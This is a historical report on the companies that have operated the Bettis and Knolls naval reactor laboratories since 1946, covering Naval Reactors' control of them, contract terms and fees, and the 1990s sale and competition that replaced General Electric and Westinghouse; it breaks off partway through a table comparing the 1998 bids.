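# The companies that have run the Bettis and Knolls naval reactor laboratories, 1946 to 2026

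## What are Bettis and Knolls, and what does it mean for a company to run them?

The Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory, near Pittsburgh, and the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory, near Schenectady, New York, design the nuclear reactors that power U.S. Navy submarines and aircraft carriers. The federal government owns both laboratories, but private companies have always run them under contract. Westinghouse and General Electric did so from the 1940s, followed later by Martin Marietta, Lockheed Martin and Bechtel. The engineering company Fluor has run them since October 2018. One government office, Naval Reactors, has directed the naval work throughout.

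### The laboratories and their sites

Bettis occupies about 202 acres in West Mifflin, Pennsylvania, on the site of Pittsburgh's first airfield. Its engineers developed the power plant of the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine, which went to sea in 1955. Fluor Marine Propulsion's *Environmental Summary Report for the Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory* (2022) also credits them with the power plants of the cruiser *Long Beach*, the first nuclear surface ship, and the *Enterprise*, the first nuclear carrier, and with Shippingport, the first full-scale civilian nuclear power station. Today, according to the Department of Energy's *Naval Nuclear Laboratory* page, Bettis supports the Nimitz-class carriers and the Seawolf-class attack submarines, and leads the reactor plant design for the Ford class, the newest carriers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) reports that the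 laboratory supports 2,000 jobs, with about $289 million a year in wages.

General Electric set up Knolls in 1946 under contract with the Manhattan Engineer District, the wartime atomic bomb organization, to work on separating plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel, according to Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory (KAPL)*. Naval work started there in 1950 and was all the laboratory did by the middle of the decade. Its first naval reactor was cooled by liquid sodium and powered the *Seawolf*, the second nuclear submarine. Knolls then developed pressurized-water plants for the submarine *Triton* and the cruiser *Bainbridge*, and later plants and long-lived cores for the Los Angeles class of attack submarines and the Ohio class of ballistic missile submarines. It is now the lead laboratory for the Virginia-class attack submarines and for the Columbia class, which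 will replace the Ohio class.

Bettis handles most of the carriers and Knolls most of the submarines, but the division is loose. Bettis handles the Seawolf-class submarines of the 1990s, which are unrelated to the 1950s Knolls submarine of the same name. Fluor Marine Propulsion's *Knolls Laboratory Environmental Summary Report* (2022) lists the Ford carriers among the ships that Knolls also works on.

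Two outlying sites do work that can't be done in an office park outside Pittsburgh or Schenectady. One of them, the Kenneth A. Kesselring Site, covers 3,900 acres of mostly wooded land at West Milton, New York. Its staff run prototypes, which are complete working propulsion plants on land, to test designs and train the sailors who will operate them at sea. The first began operating in 1955, and four more followed between 1958 and 1979. By 2022 only one was still running. The site had trained more than 58,200 operators by then, according to Fluor Marine Propulsion's *Kenneth A. Kesselring Site Environmental Summary Report* (2022).

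The Naval Reactors Facility, in southeastern Idaho, once had three prototypes as well, called S1W, A1W and S5G. *Preserving the Past, Clearing the Future* (Harrison, 2025) describes their demolition. The last letter of each code stands for the company that designed the reactor, W for Westinghouse and G for General Electric. The facility still handles spent fuel. Trains bring the fuel from the shipyards and prototypes to the Expended Core Facility, where staff inspect it and prepare it for eventual disposal (Department of Energy, 2016). They also examine some of it closely to compare the reactor cores' performance with the designers' predictions.

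Since 2016 Naval Reactors has used the name Naval Nuclear Laboratory for Bettis, Knolls, Kesselring and the Idaho facility together, including their staff. It is not the name of a company.

### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors is a single office that belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. It dates from 1948, and from February 1949 Captain (later Admiral) Hyman Rickover ran its work for both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency whose reactor programs the Department of Energy eventually inherited. President Ronald Reagan formalized the arrangement in Executive Order 12344 on February 1, 1982, the day after Rickover retired. Under the order, which the Reagan Library (1982) reproduces, one director heads the office in both departments for an eight-year term and has "direct supervision over the Bettis and Knolls Atomic Power Laboratories". Congress provided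 in 1984 that the order would stay in effect, according to *History of Naval Reactors*, by an association of the program's alumni. In December 2025 Congress restated that provision in the part of the US Code on the armed forces, as Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. Chapter 84* notes. Because the order exempts the program from several Energy Department directives, Idaho National Laboratory's *Overview of INL Facilities* (2026) leaves out the activities of the Naval Reactors Facility, even though the facility is on the same federal site.

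### Public ownership, private operation

Bettis and Knolls are government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories, which means that the government owns each site and a company staffs and manages it under contract. The government did not own the Bettis site until 1957. Westinghouse had bought the airfield there in 1949, and the Atomic Energy Commission acquired it through an option in its contract with the company.

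The Department of Energy hires companies to run laboratories like Bettis and Knolls under management and operating contracts. The operator must keep the laboratories functioning for the government, rather than deliver a product as a shipyard delivers a ship. The department's *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, the 2018 contract with Fluor, makes the company responsible for "planning, managing and executing the work". The company must provide the people, equipment and services that the government does not furnish, and "otherwise do all things necessary" for safe and efficient operation. Naval Reactors keeps sole technical direction of the work, so the company has less freedom than this wording suggests.

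The government pays the operator on a cost-plus-fixed-fee basis, reimbursing its allowable costs and adding a fee set in advance. Under the 2018 contract, the department calculates a maximum fee each year by formula and multiplies it by Fluor's fee discount factor of 50 percent, the share of the maximum that the company agreed in its bid to accept. Suppose the formula yields $40 million (an invented figure) for a year in which the department expects the work to cost $1.7 billion. Fluor's fee is then $20 million, whether the work ends up costing $1.6 billion or $1.8 billion. If it costs $1.8 billion, the government also pays the extra $100 million, provided the costs are allowable.

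The actual fees have been small next to the budgets. GAO's *Westinghouse Government and Environmental Services Company, Inc* (1998), a ruling by Congress's audit office on a losing bidder's protest, gives the figures for that year's Bettis competition. The government asked bidders to propose a fee but not to estimate costs, because it said it controlled "the vast majority" of the costs itself. Bechtel's winning fee was $79 million over up to ten years, a little more than 1 percent of the $6.25 billion that the government thought the work might cost.

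This form of payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, since a company cannot raise its profit by running up the bill or skimping on tests. Officials told GAO that there was "nothing that a Bettis manager could really do to affect the profit" of the parent corporation. That seems right within a contract year but is less certain over several years, at least under the present contract, because the department recalculates the fee annually and may set a larger one if the program grows. The fixed fee also gives the company little financial reason to save money, so holding down costs is left largely to the government.

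Each operator holds two of these agreements, one with each department, because Naval Reactors has a unit in both departments and each department does its own contracting. Bechtel (1999) said that for Bettis it had a management and operations contract from the Energy Department and a research and development contract from the Naval Sea Systems Command, the Navy's shipbuilding and maintenance organization. The contracts divide the work roughly by the age of the reactor. In 1998 the Energy Department's contract covered the design and testing of new reactor plants, the test facilities at Bettis and the Expended Core Facility, while the Navy's dealt largely with upgrading and refueling plants already in service and training their operators. The government required a single proposal for both contracts and gave both to the same bidder, so one company was responsible for a reactor from design through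 shipyard work.

Press reports may include the value of only one of the two contracts. GovCon Wire's *Fluor Wins Potential $13B US Naval Nuclear Propulsion Support Contract* (2018) gives the potential value of the Navy's contract alone. The Energy Department's contract adds an estimated $17 billion, including its five-year option.

### Who is who

Four parties appear throughout this history, and everyday phrases such as "Bechtel runs Bettis" blur the distinction between at least two of them. Naval Reactors is the customer and technical director. The operator is the company that signs the contract, and the parent company owns the operator. The operator at the time employs the laboratory staff, who are the engineers, technicians and others who do the work.

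In the early decades, operator and parent were the same company, because General Electric and Westinghouse held the contracts themselves. Since then the operator has usually been a single-purpose subsidiary, a company that the parent creates only to hold the laboratory contract. NNSA's *Bechtel Marine Propulsion Selected to Manage Bettis and Knolls* (2008), from the Energy Department agency that houses Naval Reactors, calls the winner of that year's competition "a single-purpose entity". In the 1998 competition, the government required the parent to own all the shares in the new company, guarantee its performance, and keep out of Bettis's operations except where its duties as owner required it to act. The aim was to protect independent technical judgment, meaning the laboratory's freedom to give Naval Reactors advice unaffected by its parent's interests.

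Under the 1998 terms, every Bettis employee became an employee of the winning company on the first day, with equivalent base pay and benefits. A handover on these terms changes the employer and some of the senior managers, while the site, staff and work continue. This is a much smaller change than a new contractor would bring in most industries.

### The operators since 1946

| Laboratory | Operator | Parent company | Period | How the change came about |
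|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knolls | General Electric | (held the contract itself) | 1946 to 1993 | Founding contract |
| Knolls | KAPL, Inc. | Martin Marietta | 1993 to 1995 | Corporate sale |
| Knolls | KAPL, Inc. | Lockheed Martin | 1995 to January 2009 | Merger of Martin Marietta and Lockheed |
| Bettis | Westinghouse | (held the contract itself) | 1948 or 1949 to early 1999 | Founding contract |
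| Bettis | Bechtel Bettis, Inc. | Bechtel | February 1999 to January 2009 | Competition, decided August 1998 |
| Both | Bechtel Marine Propulsion Corporation | Bechtel | February 2009 to September 2018 | Government award of both laboratories to one operator, September 2008 |
| Both | Fluor Marine Propulsion, LLC | Fluor | October 2018 to the present | Competition, decided July 2018 |

Each time Knolls changed operators, Kesselring did too. GAO dates Westinghouse's start at Bettis to 1948, but the laboratory's environmental reports date it to 1949, the year they give for the company's purchase of the airfield. Fluor was still the operator in June 2026, when ExchangeMonitor's *Fluor Marine Propulsion receives $1.03 billion mod for Naval Nuclear Lab work* (2026) reported new Navy funding for its contract.

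A laboratory's operator and the operator's parent company can change separately. When Martin Marietta and Lockheed merged in 1995, KAPL, Inc. kept the Knolls contract under a new owner. In 2009, one Bechtel subsidiary replaced another as the operator of Bettis. Bettis has had three parent companies in nearly eighty years, and Knolls has had five. Two of the four changes of parent at Knolls, in 1993 and 1995, began as deals between corporations in which the laboratory was one asset among many. The competitions are better evidence than these deals that a government can pick a new company when it wants one.

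The government awarded Bechtel the Bettis contracts on August 13, 1998, according to GAO, and Bechtel Bettis' *Bettis-Pittsburgh Site Environmental Summary Report* (1999) dates the start of its operations to February 1999. In September 2008 Bechtel also won Knolls, which it took over in February 2009. A common account wrongly gives these later dates for Bechtel's arrival at Bettis, probably because both takeovers fell in February and both involved a Bechtel subsidiary. Bechtel (2008), the company's announcement of the second award, describes Bettis as "currently operated by Bechtel Bettis, Inc." and Knolls as operated by a Lockheed Martin company. The mistaken account leaves out the competition in which the government replaced Westinghouse after half a century, and the decade in which Bechtel ran Bettis while Lockheed Martin ran Knolls.

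Some proposals for advanced AI would have private companies develop it under government contract and supervision. How much control this gives a government depends partly on whether it can dismiss the company and keep the laboratory running. The US government has done this more than once at Bettis and Knolls, where it owns the sites and is the main customer.

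## How did General Electric and Westinghouse come to run the laboratories, and how did Naval Reactors gain control of each?

General Electric and Westinghouse both made electrical machinery and had supplied the Navy for decades. General Electric obtained Knolls in 1946 as part of a bargain over plutonium, and its plans for the laboratory had little to do with ships. Westinghouse set up Bettis more than two years later to build a submarine reactor. Rickover had a working partnership with Westinghouse by 1951, but in 1955 he was still fighting General Electric over the management of Knolls.

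The fullest account of these years is *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), the official history by two Atomic Energy Commission historians. Rickover suggested the book and had his staff and main contractors open their files. He saw the manuscript only when it was complete, and could correct only facts and classified details. But the book relies heavily on long interviews with his senior staff, and General Electric's managers might have described some of the disputes differently.

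### Knolls: a laboratory in return for running Hanford

In 1946 General Leslie Groves still ran American atomic work for the Army, and he needed a company to operate the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. General Electric agreed, and in exchange Groves promised that the government would provide the company with a nuclear laboratory at Schenectady. This gave General Electric what Hewlett and Duncan call "a solid claim on government funds" for Knolls.

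General Electric wanted to learn how to generate electricity from uranium. The main reactor project at Knolls was the power-breeder, a sodium-cooled reactor meant to generate electricity while producing more nuclear fuel than it consumed.

Naval work at General Electric began outside Knolls. In August 1946 Groves approved a contract for a paper study of a destroyer reactor, and engineers at another of the company's laboratories carried it out. The Navy then committed more than $2 million over two years to Project Genie, a study of using liquid metals to carry heat from a reactor to a steam plant. The Commission, which took over from the Army in January 1947, allowed only $30,000 that year for work on the reactor itself, enough to keep two engineers on it. The Commissioners feared that a submarine would distract General Electric from rebuilding Hanford, and this fear helped keep the Navy out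 of Knolls for three years.

### Why the Navy wanted two companies

The Navy could not legally develop a reactor without the Commission, and the Commission wanted scientists to lead the work. At the end of 1947 it decided to concentrate reactor development at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, which the University of Chicago operated. Argonne's director, the physicist Walter Zinn, planned to compare designs cooled by water, gas and liquid metal before choosing one to develop.

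Rickover and Admiral Earle Mills, who headed the Navy's Bureau of Ships, wanted industrial engineers in charge. A submarine's power plant had to run for long periods without failing, and its crew had to be able to repair it. Scientists who built laboratory equipment had little practice designing for either requirement.

They also wanted at least two companies, each working on a different type of reactor, so that competition would spur them and the Navy would have another type if one failed. The Manhattan Project had also followed parallel approaches during the war.

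In July 1948 the Commission refused to let General Electric build a submarine reactor. Rickover, whom Mills had just put in charge of the Navy's side, drafted a letter in which Mills threatened to contract directly with industry. Under a compromise reached at the end of August, the Commission would bring in Westinghouse to work with Argonne, and the Navy could approach General Electric.

In the talks, General Electric would build only the type of reactor that its scientists were already studying. One or two of these might use as much scarce uranium-235 as six of the type Rickover preferred. He suspected that the company wanted Navy money to rescue its breeder reactor and warned Mills that they might be buying into a "white elephant", so he turned to Westinghouse.

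### Bettis: a laboratory for one customer

Westinghouse was the smaller company, and its president, Gwilym Price, feared that Hanford and Knolls had already given General Electric the lead in atomic energy. In October 1948 he created an atomic power division to work only on the submarine reactor. He put Charles Weaver, aged 34, in charge and let him recruit from the rest of the company, although some managers objected to losing their best people.

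Westinghouse signed a preliminary contract with the Commission on December 10, 1948. It agreed to build a submarine power plant "within the shortest practicable time", beginning with a prototype on land. Argonne would supply the basic design and approve the drawings.

The full contract followed on July 15, 1949. Nobody could list in advance everything Westinghouse would have to do, so James Ramey, a Commission lawyer, instead had the parties promise to work "in a spirit of partnership and friendly cooperation".

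Westinghouse's contract was already cost-plus-fixed-fee, and the Commission's schedule set the fee at 5 percent of the first $5 million of estimated cost, 4 percent of the next $5 million and 3 percent of the next $10 million. For fiscal year 1950 the parties expected costs of $2,431,430, so Westinghouse's fee was $121,570, a much higher rate than Bechtel accepted in 1998. A year with $20 million of estimated costs would have earned Westinghouse $750,000, or 3.75 percent.

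The loose description of the work suited Rickover. He thought that a contract guaranteed nothing by itself and that its value depended on how the customer enforced it. Loose terms also made it easy to add work. The submarine reactor needed large amounts of zirconium, a metal that resists corrosion and absorbs few neutrons, but the only American producer of the purest form had made about 86 pounds in 1948. In July 1950 Rickover authorized Weaver to build a plant at Bettis that could make 3,000 pounds a month. Lawton Geiger, who managed the Commission's Pittsburgh office, found a way to fit the plant into the existing contract, and it was running a little more than twelve weeks later.

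Weaver chose the site, a 160-acre airfield. Its hangars became workshops, and builders used the runways as roads. Westinghouse owned the land until the government bought it in 1957, although the government was paying to equip the laboratory. The Commission had an option to buy the land, without which Westinghouse could have kept the site if the two had fallen out.

### What the companies supplied

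The government had the money, uranium and legal authority, but not the engineers. In 1947 Rickover counted no more than 75 people in the country trained in nuclear engineering, and no official in the Navy or the Commission had ever designed a reactor.

Westinghouse had not designed a reactor, whereas Argonne had designed at least six that worked. But Westinghouse had experience making reliable machinery, and its managers could quickly build up a large engineering organization. Bettis had about 70 scientists and engineers in September 1949. By the end of the 1950s it employed about 5,300 people, 1,300 of them scientists and engineers, according to *S&T in the Naval Reactors Program, 1949-1959*, an account by Bovey, a former submarine commander.

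At the start, General Electric was larger than Westinghouse, had one of the few big research laboratories in American industry, and already had a team of reactor scientists at Knolls. Mills thought it the best-qualified company for the job. But the Knolls team already wanted to build a reactor of its own.

### How Knolls became a naval laboratory

By early 1949 General Electric's leaders knew that their breeder had little chance of producing more fuel than it consumed, because early assumptions about the physics had proved wrong. They wanted to build it anyway, as a step toward reactors for power stations or ships. The Commission was reluctant to cancel the breeder because its advisers worried that this would harm a reactor program that had already changed direction too often, and because the Commission still depended on General Electric to run Hanford.

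In August 1949 Rickover went to Schenectady and argued that General Electric needed new work for its reactor staff, in a field that Westinghouse had already entered. Harry Winne, the vice president for engineering, conceded that people would soon be free. The company also agreed to move Project Genie into Knolls. The move gave Rickover control of Genie because it put the project under a Commission contract, out of reach of rival officers in the Bureau of Ships.

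The Commission had demanded a full study of the breeder by February 15, 1950, but General Electric could deliver only a summary. Kenneth Kingdon, the technical director of Knolls, could not assure Rickover that the reactor would serve as a prototype for a ship. On March 17 the Commission's general manager declined to authorize construction. Rickover then dealt with possible objections in Congress, where some members saw the breeder as the country's best hope for civilian nuclear power and others worried about weapons production.

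In early April 1950, General Electric proposed assigning about a hundred people, roughly half of the technical staff at Knolls, to work for Hanford and moving the others from the breeder to a submarine reactor. The Commission accepted on April 12.

Rickover got his way, but two years of argument had achieved little until the breeder failed on technical grounds. General Electric needed the Commission's money to build a large reactor at Knolls, and after March 1950 the Commission would pay for a naval one. The company's importance at Hanford had protected the breeder only while it still looked promising.

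General Electric gave up the breeder reactor but kept control of the laboratory. It divided authority at Knolls between a general manager, William Milton, and Kingdon, a physicist more interested in research and civilian power than in submarines. It gave Rickover two days' notice before reorganizing the laboratory in June 1951. Ralph Cordiner, the company's president, regarded him as one customer among many.

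Bovey describes Knolls as joining the naval program gradually between 1950 and 1955. Hewlett and Duncan report that in the summer of 1955 General Electric had still not agreed to devote the laboratory entirely to Rickover's projects. Their evidence is stronger because they worked from the program's own files, so the conversion was probably not complete before the mid-1950s.

### How Rickover directed the work

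Rickover's authority came from holding a post in each agency. He could press the Navy as a Commission official, or the Commission as a naval officer, when either was slow to act. He sometimes drafted a request from one agency and then the other agency's approval of it. The Commission post mattered more at the laboratories because, according to Bovey, almost 90 percent of the program's research and development money came through the Commission.

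Geiger was Rickover's representative at Pittsburgh, and the naval officer Jack LaSpada was his representative at Knolls. Rickover also had representatives in shipyards and factories, who wrote to him every week. According to the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), by a submarine officer who had known Rickover since the 1940s, these reports were meant for Rickover alone, and people called the representatives who wrote them "Rickover's spies".

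His engineers in Washington dealt with the laboratories' engineers by telephone every day and in person most weeks, and did not have to go through the companies' managers. Headquarters had about 90 scientists and engineers by 1957 and about 120 by 1959, compared with some 2,000 at the laboratories. Hewlett and Duncan contrast this with the usual government project office, whose staff administered the contract and left technical decisions to the experts they had hired.

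In principle, Rickover's staff could question, object and suggest, but could not give a contractor an order. Rickover wanted the company to remain responsible for the design and to prove by testing that its equipment worked. In practice, contractors came to treat suggestions as orders, and headquarters sometimes rejected one solution after another until the laboratory proposed the one headquarters already had in mind.

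Rickover also resisted other officials who tried to take over a company's responsibilities. In 1950 the manager of the Commission's Idaho site wanted to control the construction contracts for the Westinghouse prototype there. Rickover refused because he could not hold Westinghouse accountable for work that someone else directed. He threatened to find another site, though his schedule made that hardly practical, and he got his way. The Idaho manager became the Commission's official representative for the construction, but Geiger acted for him and had actual control.

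Rickover's influence over senior appointments was greater at Bettis. In 1949 he complained to Weaver's superior that the laboratory still had no technical director. Weaver appointed one that September, with Rickover's approval. According to Bovey, the general rule from the early 1950s was that the companies chose and trained their own staff, but Naval Reactors evaluated the staff and demanded that the companies replace anyone it found lacking in ability or dedication.

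### Two attempts to settle differences

By the spring of 1951 the Westinghouse prototype was falling behind schedule. Any complaint from Washington could set off an urgent meeting at Bettis that took engineers away from their regular work for days. One dispute concerned the control rods, which regulate the reactor. Argonne had proposed moving them in groups, with complicated gearing inside the reactor vessel. Rickover's staff disliked the idea but had little reason to think a separate drive for each rod would work either.

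Rickover proposed what he called a "Quaker meeting". Three men from Bettis and three from the government's side shut themselves in a conference room in June, prepared to sit in silence if necessary until they could talk frankly. They needed ten days to get past their mutual distrust. They then agreed to abandon the grouped system and give each rod its own drive. They also concluded that both sides were to blame for the constant emergencies, since headquarters treated every problem as a crisis and Bettis overreacted.

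The outcome matched the doubts of Rickover's staff, but Bettis engineers had also reached it. It probably helped that Price was determined to make the project succeed and that Bettis had no other work to protect.

In early 1952 Rickover persuaded General Electric to try the same thing. His project officer for the Knolls reactor had just complained that "we are not working as a team". Two of the men who had represented headquarters at Bettis took part, but the group never built trust and gave up after a few sessions. Milton resigned in May. The two companies saw the customer's role differently. Rickover expected to be a partner in the engineering, and in 1954 he summed up General Electric's attitude as "Give us money, do not bother us, and we will do the job."

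### Two laboratories to compare

With two laboratories, Rickover could judge each by the other's results, and Knolls compared poorly. Its first prototype began operating in 1955, more than two years after Westinghouse's. The sodium coolant made repairs difficult, and leaks appeared in the prototype's steam equipment and later in the *Seawolf*'s. In November 1956 Rickover decided to abandon sodium and put a water-cooled reactor in the ship.

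By then Rickover had considered taking other work away from General Electric. In 1955 Knolls was making slow progress on a new submarine plant, and his staff discussed moving the project to Bettis. The officer in charge of it thought Bettis could probably build the plant faster, at lower cost and without a prototype. Rickover left the project at Knolls, partly because he thought the plant would suit missile submarines and partly because he wanted a competitor to Westinghouse in water-cooled reactors.

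His decision shows the limits of this kind of leverage, since moving the work would have punished General Electric but also left the Navy more dependent on Westinghouse. The reasons for having two laboratories had also changed. Once both were designing water-cooled reactors, the second laboratory no longer protected the Navy if one type of reactor failed, and the case for keeping it depended more on competition.

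Argonne was easier to drop. Zinn refused to let Rickover direct work there, and the submarine was only one of the laboratory's projects. Rickover moved the engineering to Bettis as fast as he could, and by mid-1951 Argonne's role in the project was ending. This early replacement of one contractor by another, which covered only part of a laboratory's work, was possible because Westinghouse engineers had been working alongside Argonne's since 1948.

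### General Electric tries to go around Rickover

In 1955 General Electric proposed to work with the ship designers Gibbs & Cox and the Bath Iron Works shipyard on a study of reactors for surface ships. The next year it offered to pay a quarter of the cost if it could choose the staff and direct the study alone. Rickover objected that the proposal contained no new engineering idea. He also accused the company of trying to move the best engineers at Knolls to its commercial projects.

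Admiral Albert Mumma, now head of the Bureau of Ships, gave the three companies a contract anyway. In July 1957 they recommended a gas-cooled reactor, claiming that it would make the power plant much lighter. Rickover's engineers had already studied and rejected gas cooling for ships, and they easily refuted the claim. Even so, killing the proposal took until late 1958.

Rickover prevailed because his office could check the companies' engineering itself. It took him more than three years because Mumma and other senior officers, though they respected his staff's competence, reasonably doubted that a single office should decide which reactors the Navy could consider. An office strong enough to overrule its contractors could also shut out good ideas, and Rickover's hostility to outside proposals did little to ease that concern. Hewlett and Duncan conclude that his technical judgment seems to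 have been correct in this case.

### The position in 1982

When Rickover retired in January 1982, General Electric had run Knolls for about 36 years and Westinghouse had run Bettis for about 33. Both companies held sole-source contracts, which the government awards without competing bids. The government did not hold a competition for either laboratory until sixteen years later.

In some ways either company would have been easier to replace than in 1950. The government now owned both sites, and Naval Reactors had its own engineers, who knew the work in detail and could have guided a new contractor. General Electric had given up Hanford in the 1960s, so the government could deal with the company over Knolls without worrying about plutonium production. Bettis had always stood apart from the rest of Westinghouse, so it would have been easier to separate.

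The staff were the harder problem because they worked directly for General Electric and Westinghouse, not for a subsidiary that could pass to a new owner. A new operator would have had to persuade thousands of people to change employers, and nobody had tested whether they would.

There were also few obvious candidates. Combustion Engineering had run a third naval laboratory in Connecticut since the late 1950s, but it was much smaller than Bettis and Knolls. Rickover had kept Knolls in the program to preserve competition, which would have ended if one company ran both Bettis and Knolls.

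A change of company was therefore possible in 1982, but it would have been slow and risky. Naval Reactors had little need of one, because it could already redirect the work and press for the removal of managers it considered weak. It was less certain how much of this power would outlast Rickover, who had built it up over more than three decades and, according to the foreword to Duncan's book, had made sure that he had no heir apparent. Reagan's executive order gave Rickover's successors formal authority over the laboratories, but it could not give them his reputation with the companies or his friends in Congress.

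## How did the founding companies leave, through a sale at Knolls and a competition at Bettis?

General Electric left Knolls in April 1993, when it sold its aerospace business, including the operation of the laboratory, to the defense contractor Martin Marietta. Martin Marietta merged with Lockheed two years later, so Knolls had its third parent company before any company had bid to run it. Westinghouse lost Bettis in 1998, when the government invited bids to run that laboratory for the first time in fifty years and chose Bechtel. Westinghouse protested to GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, which ruled against it on December 4, 1998.

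### The sale of Knolls

Defense budgets were falling after the Cold War, and Martin Marietta's chairman, Norman Augustine, thought the contractors that combined early would survive. On November 23, 1992, he and General Electric announced that Martin Marietta would buy GE's aerospace unit, in which submarine reactors were a sideline. The Seattle Times' *Aerospace -- Ge Sells Aerospace Unit* (1992) put the price at $3.05 billion and reported that the purchase would nearly double Martin Marietta's revenue and make it the leading contractor in satellites and missile defense.

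General Electric and Martin Marietta completed the sale on April 2, 1993. In Martin Marietta's *1993 Annual Report*, Augustine and the company's president, Thomas Young, told shareholders that it had taken over the management of Knolls "as part of the combination with GE Aerospace". In the same year the company also gained Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons, but through a contract award from the Energy Department rather than the purchase of a business.

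By the end of 1993, Knolls was operated by KAPL, Inc., a Martin Marietta subsidiary with its own president. KAPL belonged to the company's Services Group, whose other units ran a computer center for the EPA and supported military training ranges. The company's Energy Group, which had the longest experience of running atomic plants for the government, managed the Energy Department's sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but did not oversee Knolls.

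General Electric kept a stake in Martin Marietta, the new parent of its old laboratory. It took $1 billion of the sale price in preferred stock and could nominate two Martin Marietta directors, according to Deseret News' *Martin Marietta agrees to buy GE Aerospace* (1992). It later traded the stock for three Lockheed Martin businesses, Flight International reported.

The sale also moved the staff from General Electric to KAPL, Inc., so a new owner could take over the whole organization by acquiring that company or its parent.

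### What consent did the government have?

Federal law forbids a company to transfer a government contract to another company. *Novation and Change of Name Agreements* (Ford, 2022) quotes the statute, which says an attempted transfer "annuls the contract" as far as the government is concerned. Companies usually avoid this through a novation, an agreement in which the government accepts a new company in place of the one that signed.

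*Subpart 42.12*, which contains the federal purchasing rules on novation, now allows the government to accept a successor when this is in its interest and the successor has acquired all the assets used to perform the contract. If the government refuses, the original company remains bound, and the government can terminate the contract for default if that company fails to perform. A purchase of the contractor's stock requires no novation if the same legal company still holds the contract, controls the assets and does the work. Even then, the government and the contractor may need a formal agreement on problems raised by the new ownership.

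General Electric held the Knolls contracts itself before the sale, and KAPL, Inc. held them afterward. Because the contracting party had changed, the government had to agree under these rules. It seems to have carried the old contracts over instead of writing new ones. The Knolls environmental report for 1991, when General Electric ran the laboratory, gives the same Energy Department contract number as its report for 1999, when Lockheed Martin owned KAPL, Inc. The Navy's contract also stayed in force. Aviation Week's *KAPL, Inc* (1998) reported that the Navy had added work to a contract with KAPL whose number dates from 1991.

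Much less is known about how Naval Reactors used its power to object. Augustine and Young mentioned no conditions in their letter to shareholders. When he announced the deal, Augustine said only that it was his "hope that the government will be supportive", referring to the whole purchase, of which Knolls was a small part. Naval Reactors may have questioned Martin Marietta closely in private, as its director had the authority to do, but there is no sign that it compared Martin Marietta with other companies. It could either accept the buyer General Electric had found or insist on keeping an operator that had already agreed to leave.

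The government's position was weaker in the next change. Lockheed and Martin Marietta were the second- and third-largest defense contractors when they agreed to merge in a $10 billion stock swap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Martin Marietta, Lockheed to Form Aerospace Giant* (1994). They signed the agreement on August 29, 1994, and amended it the following February, according to Lockheed Martin's stock registration. KAPL, Inc. remained the operator, and only the ownership above it changed. The law firm Freshfields calls the limits of the rule for contracts that pass automatically, as in some mergers, "notoriously ill-defined", but that uncertainty matters most when the contractor itself is absorbed into another company. KAPL was not absorbed, so the government probably had no novation to refuse.

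An agency can secure a stronger right of consent by writing it into its own documents. After the same merger, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian users of nuclear material, sent Lockheed Martin a notice of violation, according to the commission's index entry for the letter, NRC (2024). It objected that Martin Marietta Technologies' license should not have changed hands without its written consent. The license was unrelated to Knolls, but the government gave itself a similar right when it next wrote terms for a naval laboratory, at Bettis in 1998.

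### Westinghouse becomes a broadcaster

Westinghouse bought the CBS television network in 1995. It changed its name to CBS Corporation on December 1, 1997, according to CBS's *Application for Transfers and Amendments of Quality Assurance Program Approvals* (1998). By 1998 it was leaving engineering altogether, and its nuclear and government businesses were for sale. The government business had about 17,000 employees, who managed several nuclear sites for the Energy Department, including Savannah River in South Carolina, and made coolant pumps for naval reactors.

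On May 27, 1998, CBS created a subsidiary, Westinghouse Government and Environmental Services Company, which submitted the bid to keep running Bettis. The bid was due on June 8. On June 26, the engineering company Morrison Knudsen and British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) announced that they would buy the Westinghouse nuclear and government businesses. CNNfn's *Westinghouse Electric sold* (1998) valued the purchase at $1.2 billion, most of it in debt the buyers would take on. Morrison Knudsen was to own 60 percent and BNFL, which belonged to the British government, 40 percent.

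According to The Independent, Bechtel had also tried to buy these businesses as part of a rival group. It lost, but it was one of the six companies that had bid for Bettis.

GAO's ruling does not explain why the government stopped giving Westinghouse the Bettis contracts without competition. Westinghouse's departure from engineering was probably part of the reason. The government did not put Knolls out to bid at the same time, although Lockheed Martin had acquired it without competition.

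### What the government wanted from a company

The request for bids divided the technical criteria into three groups. Management counted most, followed by past performance and then by compliance with environmental, safety and health rules. Price counted least. Within management, independent technical judgment was "significantly more important" than the handover plan and the company's resources.

Bidders had to explain how Bettis would continue to give the government "unbiased, independent technical recommendations". They had to describe what the laboratory would report to the parent company, what financial goals the parent would set and whether managers' bonuses would depend on the parent's profits or stock price. This criterion addressed a problem Rickover had faced at Knolls around 1950, when General Electric kept recommending the type of reactor it already wanted to build.

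A bidder also had to promise to create a subsidiary that would work only for Naval Reactors. KAPL, Inc. had been a separate company since 1993, but it isn't clear whether Naval Reactors had asked for that. The government made such a subsidiary a written condition of the Bettis award in 1998 and required the same of bidders in 2008, as Defense Daily reported.

Under the condition, the new company had a single customer, so its managers had no other customer's interests to weigh. The parent's guarantee of performance let the government hold a large corporation responsible, even though the new company had little property of its own. The parent had to stay out of the laboratory's operations. It also needed the government's prior approval to transfer any of the subsidiary's stock, so the government could have blocked a direct sale of the operator.

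That last term did not stop another company from buying the parent. The parent could still own every share of the operator and so keep its promise. Knolls had changed hands in much this way in 1995, and Westinghouse was about to do the same.

### How the bids scored

Officials evaluated the bids in two stages. A technical panel graded each one on a five-step scale from unsatisfactory to outstanding. An award panel then reviewed the grades, converted them into scores and recommended a winner. Bidders knew that the government intended to decide without discussing the bids with them first, so they could not count on a chance to improve a weak answer.

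The table gives the final grades for the two highest-scoring bids, as reported in GAO's ruling.

| Criterion | Bechtel | Westinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Management: independent technical judgment | Outstanding (raised from excellent) | Excellent |
| Management: transition plan | Excellent | Excellent |
| Management: corporate resources | Excellent | Good |
| Past performance | Excellent | Excellent |
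| Environmental compliance | Outstanding | Excellent |
| Safety and health compliance | Outstanding | Good (lowered from excellent) |
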